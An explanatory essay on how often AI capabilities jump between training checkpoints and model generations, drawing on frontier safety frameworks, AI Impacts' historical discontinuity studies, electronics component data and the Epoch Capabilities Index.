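# How often AI capabilities jump between checkpoints and between model generations

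## What counts as a capability jump, and how is its size measured?

A capability jump is an improvement in an AI model between one measurement and the next that is much larger than expected from earlier progress. How often jumps happen affects how closely people need to monitor a model during development.

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, many times, so that the model's predictions better fit a huge body of text. In shorter rounds of post-training, the developer then trains the model on worked examples (fine-tuning) or rewards it for successful answers (reinforcement learning). Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in pretraining and post-training.

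A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves periodically during training. It is a working model, so people can test it while training continues. A generation is a released model that succeeds an earlier one, from the same developer or at the same frontier. Checkpoints and generations can be hard to tell apart because developers release several versions from one pretraining run. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as one model if most of their basic ability comes from the same foundational run. A frontier run is a training run in which a developer aims to match or exceed the best existing level of capability. Testers check whether it did by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

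### Why the interval between tests matters

Thorough tests take time and expert labour, so developers run them at intervals. Suppose a model tested slightly below the level at which it could help someone build a biological weapon, and the next test is three months away. Whether that schedule is safe depends on how much the model's capabilities can change before then.

Google's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next round of assessment. This margin is sufficient only if it is larger than the change in capability between two rounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave an earlier version of the framework 10% on evaluation frequency because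 Google had not explained what its "safety buffer" was or how it decided how often to test.

Other testing schedules use different triggers. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning triggered full testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to a public Risk Report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model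 needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, compares fixed review schedules with reviews triggered by events such as a major capability increase. A fixed date may fall at the wrong moment. An event trigger depends on the developer reporting the event, and it is also circular, because someone must measure a capability increase before it can trigger a measurement. Outsiders have had little chance to measure such increases during training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints among other internal material.

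### Four different events that people call jumps

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical example. A developer releases ten models, one every six months, each trained with four times the compute of the one before, and scores them on an index with no upper limit.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since test 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
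| Score | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 155 | 160 | 165 | 170 |
| Step | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A step is the change in measured capability between two successive measurements, whatever its size. There are nine steps here. Each step also includes the effects of any changes in how the testers ran the model. For example, the score may rise if they give the model better tools or more computing time per question, even if the weights are the same.

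The step at test 7 is a jump because it is 20 points, while the preceding trend predicts 5. Anyone measuring jumps has to decide how far above the trend a step must be to count, and whether the earlier steps formed a trend at all. If the five earlier steps had been 0, 12, −3, 14 and 2 points, they would still average 5, but a 20-point step would not be very surprising.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose that every step from test 7 onward had been 10 points instead of 5. No single step would stand out as the 20-point step did, but after three steps the models would be 15 points above the old trend, the same gap the jump produced, and the gap would keep growing. Anthropic uses a slope change of this kind as a threshold. It looks for progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three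 model generations without significant AI help in the research. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling. A slope change takes several measurements to confirm, so an evaluator who looks only for big steps can miss it for a year or more.

A pass mark can make steady progress look like a jump. If the pass mark is 128 points, the model fails at test 4 and passes at test 5. A newspaper might well call that a leap, but the score rose by the usual 5 points. Critical capability levels are pass marks in this sense, so crossing one is not by itself evidence of a jump.

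Finally, gaps between tests can make steady progress look like a jump, or hide how a real jump unfolded. If nobody runs tests 4 and 5, the recorded score goes straight from 120 to 135, three times the usual step, even though progress per year never changed. Half-yearly tests also can't show how the 20-point gain at test 7 happened. The whole departure from trend may have come in one week, or the 20 points may have accumulated evenly over six months, in which case quarterly tests would have shown two steps of 10 points. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model can change abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints, but the table is compatible with both histories.

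### Units of size

The plainest unit is the score point, usually a percentage point on one benchmark. Its trouble is that a percentage cannot leave the range from 0 to 100, so progress looks slow near either end. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors; going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. The logit corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

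where p is the share of tasks the model solves. A rise from 98% to 99% comes to 0.70 logits, about the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. The stretching has a cost. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, and close to those ends it magnifies luck: on a test with 40 questions, one more correct answer takes a model from 95% to 97.5%, which is 0.72 logits. A jump in logits near the ceiling may be one question.

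Index points avoid the ceiling by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, so harder tests still separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Points can be compared only within the same index.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons grow exponentially, so a jump is most naturally measured in doublings. An increase from one hour to four and an increase from ten hours to forty are both jumps of two doublings.

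A gain can be measured as the multiple of training compute that would have produced it on the old trend. In the invented series, each fourfold increase in compute added 5 points, so a 20-point gain should have required four such increases, or 256 times the compute. The model at test 7 used 4 times as much compute as its predecessor, which leaves a factor of 64 that compute does not explain. "Effective compute" also counts better algorithms as if they were more hardware. In Anthropic's example, three times the hardware and methods three times as efficient multiply to a ninefold increase in effective compute, and two years of such progress in one year makes an 81-fold increase.

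Years-ahead size turns a gain in any of these units into time. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that collected cases of sudden technological progress in order to judge how likely AI is to see one. For each new data point the group takes the gain since the last one, divides by the previous yearly rate, and subtracts the years that actually went by:

years ahead = (new value − old value) / previous rate − years elapsed

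AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new development took it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For test 7, the same calculation gives 20/10 − 0.5, or 1.5 years.

The subtraction at the end of the formula keeps gaps in observation, like the one between tests 3 and 6, from being counted as jumps. It also means that a sudden catch-up does not register. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, the formula returns zero, a consequence AI Impacts accepts. Dates can also mislead, because when AI Impacts knows only that progress came somewhere between 2010 and 2015, it records the progress under 2015.

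Years-ahead size is useful because it puts a cotton gin and a language model on one scale, but it is sensitive to the previous rate of progress. If the measure in the example had been rising by 0.2 units a year instead of 2, the same 200 units would count as a jump of 995 years. When earlier progress was nearly flat, almost any increase looks enormous. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. If that trend is treated as compound growth of a third of one per cent a year, which at 600 units is the same 2 units, the jump shrinks from 95 years to about 81.

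The size of a jump also depends on which past period is used to calculate the rate of progress. AI Impacts calculates the average rate between two chosen data points, and its researchers judge by eye where a trend begins. After one jump they generally keep the old rate; after two in a row they start a new, faster trend. This choice makes a large difference in a short series. If test 8 had added another 20 points, it would have been 1.5 years ahead of the trend at the old rate of 10 points a year, but only 0.8 years ahead at the average rate since test 1, which the first jump had already raised to 15 points a year.

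### A rate needs a denominator

A base rate is how often an event occurs per stated unit in a stated class of cases. "Jumps are rare" is not a base rate because it leaves out the unit. If a jump in the invented series is any step more than one year ahead of trend, there is one, at test 7. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend, so tests 1 and 2 could not have shown a jump and the count includes only tests 3 to 10. Those tests cover eight measurements, four years and eight fourfold increases in compute, or sixteen doublings.

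| Denominator | Jumps in the series | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Per trend | 1 in 1 | Whether a series like this contains a jump at any point |
| Per measurement | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | Whether the next test will show one |
| Per year | 1 in 4 years (0.25) | How many to expect in a year of progress |
| Per doubling of training compute | 1 in 16 (6.25%) | How many to expect as training grows |

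All of these figures come from one event. The same spread appears in real data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found its largest and clearest jumps in 32% of trends, in 1.4% of data points, and at a rate of 0.001 per trend per year.

The per-trend rate grows with the length of the record, since a longer history has more chances for a jump. With only one series, the rate of 100% is uninformative. Adding three equally long series with no jump would lower it to 25% and the per-measurement rate to 1 in 32. The per-measurement rate also depends on how often people test. If the developer had tested a model every quarter, and the departure from trend had come within one of those quarters, there would be one jump in 17 eligible tests but still roughly one in four years. If the 20 points had instead come evenly over the half year, each quarterly step would be 0.75 years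 ahead of trend, which is under the cut-off, so there would be no jumps.

An evaluator's forecast can depend on whether the rate of jumps is measured per year or per doubling of training compute. If the next model arrives after the usual six months with the usual four times the compute, both rates give about a 12% chance of a jump. If it arrives after six months with sixteen times the compute, the yearly rate still gives about 12%, but the rate per doubling gives about 25%. We can't tell from this series which is right, because time and compute always rose together in it. Within a single training run, elapsed time matters even less, and the natural denominator is the amount of training between two checkpoints. All of these rates are also very uncertain because they are based on only one event. If jumps occur independently at a constant rate, one jump in four years is compatible, at the 95%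 level, with anything from one in about 160 years to 1.4 a year.

Choosing the class of cases is harder than choosing the unit. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate for a new case, and every new case belongs to many such sets. The next frontier run is a piece of technology, a language model, a product of one particular developer, and perhaps the first run to use some new training method. Jumps may be rare in one of these classes and common in another, and probability theory has no rule for picking among them. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them, perhaps only three. The way cases are selected also affects the rate. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offers its rates only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*,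 Meta picks a "reference class" of comparable models for each new frontier model, based on expected capabilities, intended uses, compute and other factors. Performance against the expectations for that class is one of its triggers for further tests. An ordinary run will look like a jump if Meta picks models that are too weak, and a real jump can look like ordinary progress if it picks models that are too strong.

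## How often did earlier technologies advance in jumps?

The broadest reference class for a new AI model is all technology. AI Impacts looked for jumps in records of technologies from pyramids to superconductors. Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the main authors.

### How AI Impacts found its jumps

The project began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a bounty on the AI Impacts website, and the researchers found some by searching Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. When they described their method in December 2019, they still had around fifty suggestions that they had not started or not finished investigating, and they had found no relevant data for many of them.

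The researchers then had to choose what to measure for each technology. A new cotton gin might change how much cotton each worker cleans per day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, and one of these can jump without the others. The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easily available data. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

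AI Impacts treated past progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. A data point counted as a jump if it was at least ten years ahead of that trend, and as a large jump if it was at least a hundred years ahead. Many of these jumps aren't very surprising, because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to establish a trend with much confidence. So a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the ones that did "robust".

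| | At least 10 years ahead | At least 100 years ahead | Robust, either size | Robust and at least 100 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust, so most are weak evidence of sudden change. Large jumps were more often robust (14 of 39) than smaller ones (6 of 49). Book production shows how noisy data can produce the others. Its data come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years and contain five jumps, four of them large, but the series is so noisy that a point can easily land a century away from the best guess.

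AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* attributes the 14 large robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Some events produced jumps in more than one trend, so the 38 trends aren't independent trials. The transatlantic flight, for instance, set a record both for carrying passengers and for delivering a military payload. If we count by area instead, 9 of the 21 areas (43%) contain a large robust jump, compared with 32% of trends.

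Such jumps were rare but accounted for a fair amount of progress. On average, they made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend and 14% of its total progress. In trends with at least one jump, they made up 4.9% of the points and 38% of the progress.

The jumps were also unevenly spread across the trends. Sixteen of the trends follow a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these contain 73 of the 88 jumps. Six follow something closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and these contain two jumps, neither large. This is probably because a builder can push one feature far ahead by neglecting the rest. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres high, which was 227 years ahead of trend, but it had a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could only hit targets the size of a city. However, six trends that follow a product's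 purpose is a small sample. Even if a third of all such trends contained a large jump, there would be a 9% chance of finding none in six.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often came together. AI Impacts noticed that the rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After the 1987 discovery, which was 140 years ahead of trend, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace presents the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check, but if it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

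### Explosives, telegraphs and ships

Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the collection. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives rose from roughly half to roughly twice the energy of TNT per kilogram. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts them around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend is linear or leaves out early gunpowder.

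Nuclear weapons let a bomber carry thousands of times more explosive energy, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 for the same energy if we count only production, and $111,000 if we include development. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb. Explosive power per dollar would matter to a military planner with a fixed budget, but a city within range of a bomber would care more about how much energy it could carry.

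Whether the telegraph counts as a jump also depends on the metric. Until 1858 a message crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took over a week. The first cable worked for only six weeks and needed more than sixteen hours to transmit a message from Queen Victoria, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* still puts it 2,085 years ahead of trend. The cable that replaced it in 1866 was another 1,335 years ahead. These figures are for a 140-character message, a length AI Impacts describes as somewhat arbitrary. For messages of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster than the first cable, so a metric based on messages that long would show no progress in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also found no jump of over ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the bandwidth-distance product, which combines how much data a link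 carries with how far it carries it.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't improve the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it had been able to make the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ocean liners, according to AI Impacts. By the time planes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record improved all at once by what had taken aircraft sixteen years to achieve. In the payload trend, the jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have predicted the jump.

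The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. There is no long record of the world's largest ships, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The size of the jump depends almost entirely on the trend assumed for those warships. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, depending on whether size means displacement or tonnage.

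An exponential curve doubles at regular intervals. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The Royal Navy's ships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. This limits how many years ahead of the curve a ship can be. If the curve reaches infinity in 1870, even an infinitely large ship launched in 1858 is only 12 years ahead. The *Great Eastern* was therefore about as far ahead as it could have been. Using a hyperbolic curve instead of an exponential one also removes 17 smaller jumps that AI Impacts counted among the warships.

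The hyperbola fits the earlier data better, but it would have predicted later ships very badly. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The 400-year figure exaggerates how surprising the ship was to someone who had watched the warships grow, but describing it as a jump of 11 years makes it sound like an ordinary part of a trend that was about to break down.

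### Chess and image recognition

Two of the trends concern AI. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best chess program's Elo rating, a score based on results against other players, from 1984 to 2018. The rating never got more than ten years ahead of trend. Progress was so regular that a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate stood out.

The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. Many researchers regard it as the start of modern AI, so it was an obvious candidate for a jump. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years of the contest, whether they used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

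These results are less reassuring than they seem, because a threshold of ten years is very high for a field that changes quickly. The chess ratings are year-end figures, so a program four years ahead of trend had made about five years' progress in one. A safety margin that allowed for one ordinary year of progress would have needed to be about five times as large. AI Impacts did not count this as a jump because it fell short of ten years. But companies now schedule tests of their models months apart, and a gain of that size would matter a great deal to them.

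Another problem with the AlexNet result is that error rates can't fall below zero. If the error rate had been 26% and falling by 2.5 points a year, a system that made no errors the next year would have achieved 10.4 years of progress in one year. That would have put it 9.4 years ahead of trend, which still would not have counted as a jump. The logarithm and the inverse of the error rate don't have this limit, but two years is a short time from which to estimate any trend.

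### Why 32% is only a loose upper bound

The main reason is that AI Impacts looked for trends where jumps seemed likely, because its researchers wanted to learn how easy large jumps were to find and when they tend to happen. They thought the frequency of jumps would be hard to estimate properly because good data are so rare.

The 32% figure is a loose bound. The selection of trends makes it too high, but gaps in the records could make it too low. For some trends the researchers had only part of the history, and they may have missed jumps in the rest. The message-speed series leaves out everything between 1493 and 1841. For explosives, they checked whether nuclear weapons were a jump but didn't look for earlier ones.

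Gaps in the historical record can also make steady progress look like a jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the machines in between. Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, which prompted AI Impacts to study cotton gins, appears only 10 to 25 years ahead. If historians remember the milestones and forget the incremental improvements, old technologies will seem to have advanced more abruptly than they did.

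The number of jumps in land speed records also depends on the trend chosen, though less than it does for ships. Fitting a single straight line to the whole history gives no jumps of more than ten years' progress. Fitting several straight lines to the same records gives four, of between 12 and 25 years.

The rate per year is even less stable. The average across trends is about one large robust jump per thousand years. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of every metric, the rate was about one in five thousand years, but that includes thousands of early years with hardly any data. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, perhaps because progress was faster or perhaps only because people kept better records. A rate that includes the Bronze Age is probably a poor guide to how often a modern industry will see jumps. But jumps haven't obviously become more frequent within the modern period. Of the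 nine events since 1900 that produced a robust jump of any size, seven had happened by 1960.

### A sample chosen without looking for jumps

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, assuming that its editors hadn't been thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had advanced in a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample.

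To compare this with the AI Impacts figure, Sempere assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would turn out to be large and robust if someone collected the data. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. He thought this was probably too strict, because the robustness test excludes real jumps that have poor evidence. His example was the printing press. The price of books fell sharply after its invention, but AI Impacts didn't count this as robust because the price seems to have fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

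In the discussion that followed, an AI Impacts researcher explained that the 32% is the share of strong candidates that careful measurement confirmed, whereas Sempere had estimated how many technologies would be strong candidates. Multiplying the two, as Sempere in effect did, is therefore reasonable. Eight technologies appeared in both studies, and Sempere had marked seven of them as plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those seven (43%), which suggests that his assumption of a third may be slightly low.

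But the researcher also pointed out that some of Sempere's entries are very broad. Robotics contains many technologies that could each produce a jump, whereas condoms are more or less one technology. If most of the jumps come from broad entries, the rate for a single technology must be lower. Sempere checked this by dividing his list and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, though the broad ones had more medium-sized jumps (29% against 10%). He also noted that the overlap of eight technologies was too small to settle anything, because if the true rate were 32%, finding two jumps or three would be almost equally likely.

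I would not read much into the differences between 8%, 24% and 32%. Sampling error alone makes Sempere's 24% compatible with about 14% to 37%. His figure may also be too high, because he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps, and because histories may favor technologies that changed something suddenly. Still, his sample is the better guide to what share of technologies have a big jump at some point, and it suggests a share well below half but not negligible.

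Sempere's estimate of the average wait for a big jump depends heavily on the starting date. The average was 1,055 years measured from the first mention of each technology. It was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year, measured from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. Even the second figure covers only technologies that eventually had a big jump, so the chance is lower for a technology we know nothing about.

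### Smaller advances in electronic components

Historical records are too coarse to show ordinary progress from year to year. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, the paper finds the level that only the best 1% of products reached each year. The frontier is the best such level so far, and the paper counts a rise of more than about 26% from one year with enough data to the next as an advance.

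An advance isn't necessarily a jump, since a capability that improves by 30% every year advances every year while staying on its trend. Usually, though, advances did not continue year after year. M'Hamdi and Jeong grouped consecutive years of advance into 63 episodes, and 49 of these (77.8%) lasted only one observed year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year contained an average of 79.3% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

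If progress were perfectly even, the first year would contain a third of the gain. The difference between 33% and 79% is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it looks, because some of it must come from how the windows were chosen. A window that has to start with a big gain will tend to have a big first year, even if the gains are random.

We can estimate how much this matters. The 29 capabilities had 49 advances that lasted a single year and 14 that lasted longer, which together cover at least 77 years. The frontier stalled in another 494 years, so an advance happened in roughly one year in seven. Suppose that each year's gain is independent of the others and follows an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common, larger ones are steadily rarer, and there are no distinct jumps. If we keep only the three-year windows whose first year has a gain in the top seventh, that year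 contains about 63% of the three-year gain on average.

Alternatively, suppose that each year has a one-in-seven chance of an advance, with no progress in other years. After a year with an advance, there is a 73% chance that the next two years bring none, so the first year accounts for the whole three-year gain. There is a 24% chance of one more advance, in which case the first year accounts for half the gain on average, and a 2% chance of two more, in which case it accounts for a third. Across all these cases, the first year accounts for an average of 86% of the gain.

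| Pattern of yearly gains | Episodes that last one year | First year's share of the three-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same gain every year, above the threshold | 0% | 33% |
| Random gains, mostly small, with no distinct jumps | 86% | 63% |
| An advance in one random year out of seven, otherwise nothing | 86% | 86% |
| Observed by M'Hamdi and Jeong | 78% | 79% |

The choice of windows therefore inflates the share, and explains about 30 of the 46 percentage points between even progress and the observed result. The remaining 16 points suggest that the gains are lumpier than in the exponential model. The 77.8% figure is less informative, because when advances are rare, most of them will be isolated by chance alone. The observed share is, if anything, slightly lower than chance would predict, perhaps because some capabilities advanced more often than others.

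Some of the remaining lumpiness may also come from how the frontier is measured. The frontier is the best result so far, so it can only stay flat or rise, and if a year has too little data, its gain is added to the next usable year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge both problems and say their claim needs testing against models of smooth progress and of rare events. The estimates above are a crude test of this kind, since they ignore differences between the capabilities and gains below the threshold.

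The advances were also hard to predict. In a broader set of 204 capabilities, there were 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, a rate of 11%. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast them from the history of each frontier. Adding twenty facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing near the top, made the forecasts worse. When the model with these facts put the chance of an advance between 30% and 40%, one followed only 10% of the time, close to the overall rate.

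An earlier study, Sood and Tellis (2005), provides similar evidence from 14 technologies in four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong, it found that performance improved in steps, with stretches of little improvement between the rises. Many accounts of innovation instead describe an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid improvement and a plateau.

Staircase progress, in which a technology stalls and then suddenly catches up, can be common even if hundred-year jumps are rare, because the years-ahead formula doesn't count the catch-up as a jump. Someone who tested such a technology every year might see no progress for four years, then five years' progress in the fifth.

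## How large are the steps between successive frontier models?

Frontier language models have a much shorter history than ships or telegraphs, but it contains far more data points per year. Between March 2023 and June 2026, a new model took the lead every ten weeks on average. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers that period on one scale, so it is the best single series for counting steps.

### How the index combines benchmarks

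Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They give every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the inverse of the logit, turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above that difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

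A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if a third model shares benchmarks with each of them. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute.

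The equation does not set the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change no predicted score. For the published index, Epoch AI fixes both by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. An index score of 150 therefore means nothing by itself, and it does not represent 15% more capability than 130.

Those two models were 0.84 units apart in the fit by Ho and colleagues, which lets us estimate roughly how much an ECI point changes a benchmark score. On a benchmark as gently sloped as WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a gain of 2 ECI points would raise a score of 50% to about 52%. On a benchmark with a slope five times as steep, the same gain would raise it to 60%. A gain of 6.6 points would raise it to 57% on the first benchmark and 80% on the second.

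### Seventeen steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The table lists each model that set a record on the index, based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Each step is the model's score minus the score of the previous model in the table. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, so the table includes only o1-mini, which scored higher.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Step |
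|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.64 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 142.6–147.3 | 1.96 |
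| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.33 |
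| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.77 |

The median step is 2.0 points. Two of the seventeen steps are about three times that size, and together they make up 35% of the total rise of 36.3 points. Both came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate work before they answer. The other fifteen steps are each 3.2 points or smaller.

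Most of the steps are too small to measure well. A typical 90% interval is about 5 points wide, or two and a half times the median step. The intervals of the old and new record-holders overlap at every step except the two large ones. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ in capability, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the scores of every model that took it in the same direction. But estimates of the smaller steps change as new data come in. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, the step to o3-pro was 2.0 points instead of 0.45, and the step to GPT-5 was 1.3 instead of 2.5.

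The size of even the largest step depends partly on who released first. Twelve days after o1-mini, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored 132.69. If Google had released it two weeks earlier, the step to o1-mini would have been 4.0 points. The earlier edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro only once, with a May 2024 date and a score of 132.32, so the step to o1-mini in that edition is 4.1 points.

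The largest steps also depend on where the record starts. The earlier edition goes back to December 2021, and there GPT-3.5 beat the previous record by 8.7 points and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 7.2. These would be the two largest steps in the record, but there are few benchmark scores for models that old. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, so the size of its step is very uncertain. GPT-4's gain also took a year, compared with twelve weeks for o1-mini's.

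### How far ahead of trend was September 2024?

The September 2024 step took 84 days. Its years-ahead size depends almost entirely on the choice of earlier rate.

| Rate (points a year) | Basis | September 2024 step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 years ahead |
| 6 | Line through non-reasoning records, to February 2025 | 0.9 years (10 months) ahead |
| 14 | Line through reasoning records, from September 2024 | 0.24 years (3 months) ahead |

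Only the first rate was available in September 2024. It is probably too low, because it starts from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that the record rose by only 0.3 points in the following year. The other two rates are slopes Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, and both use models that came out after the step. The 14-point rate is still useful for judging how surprising the same step would be to someone used to the current pace.

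Another way to estimate the size of the step, without choosing a rate, is to see how long non-reasoning models took to beat o1-mini's score. The first to do so was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because developers were by then putting much of their effort into reasoning models, and non-reasoning models might otherwise have improved faster.

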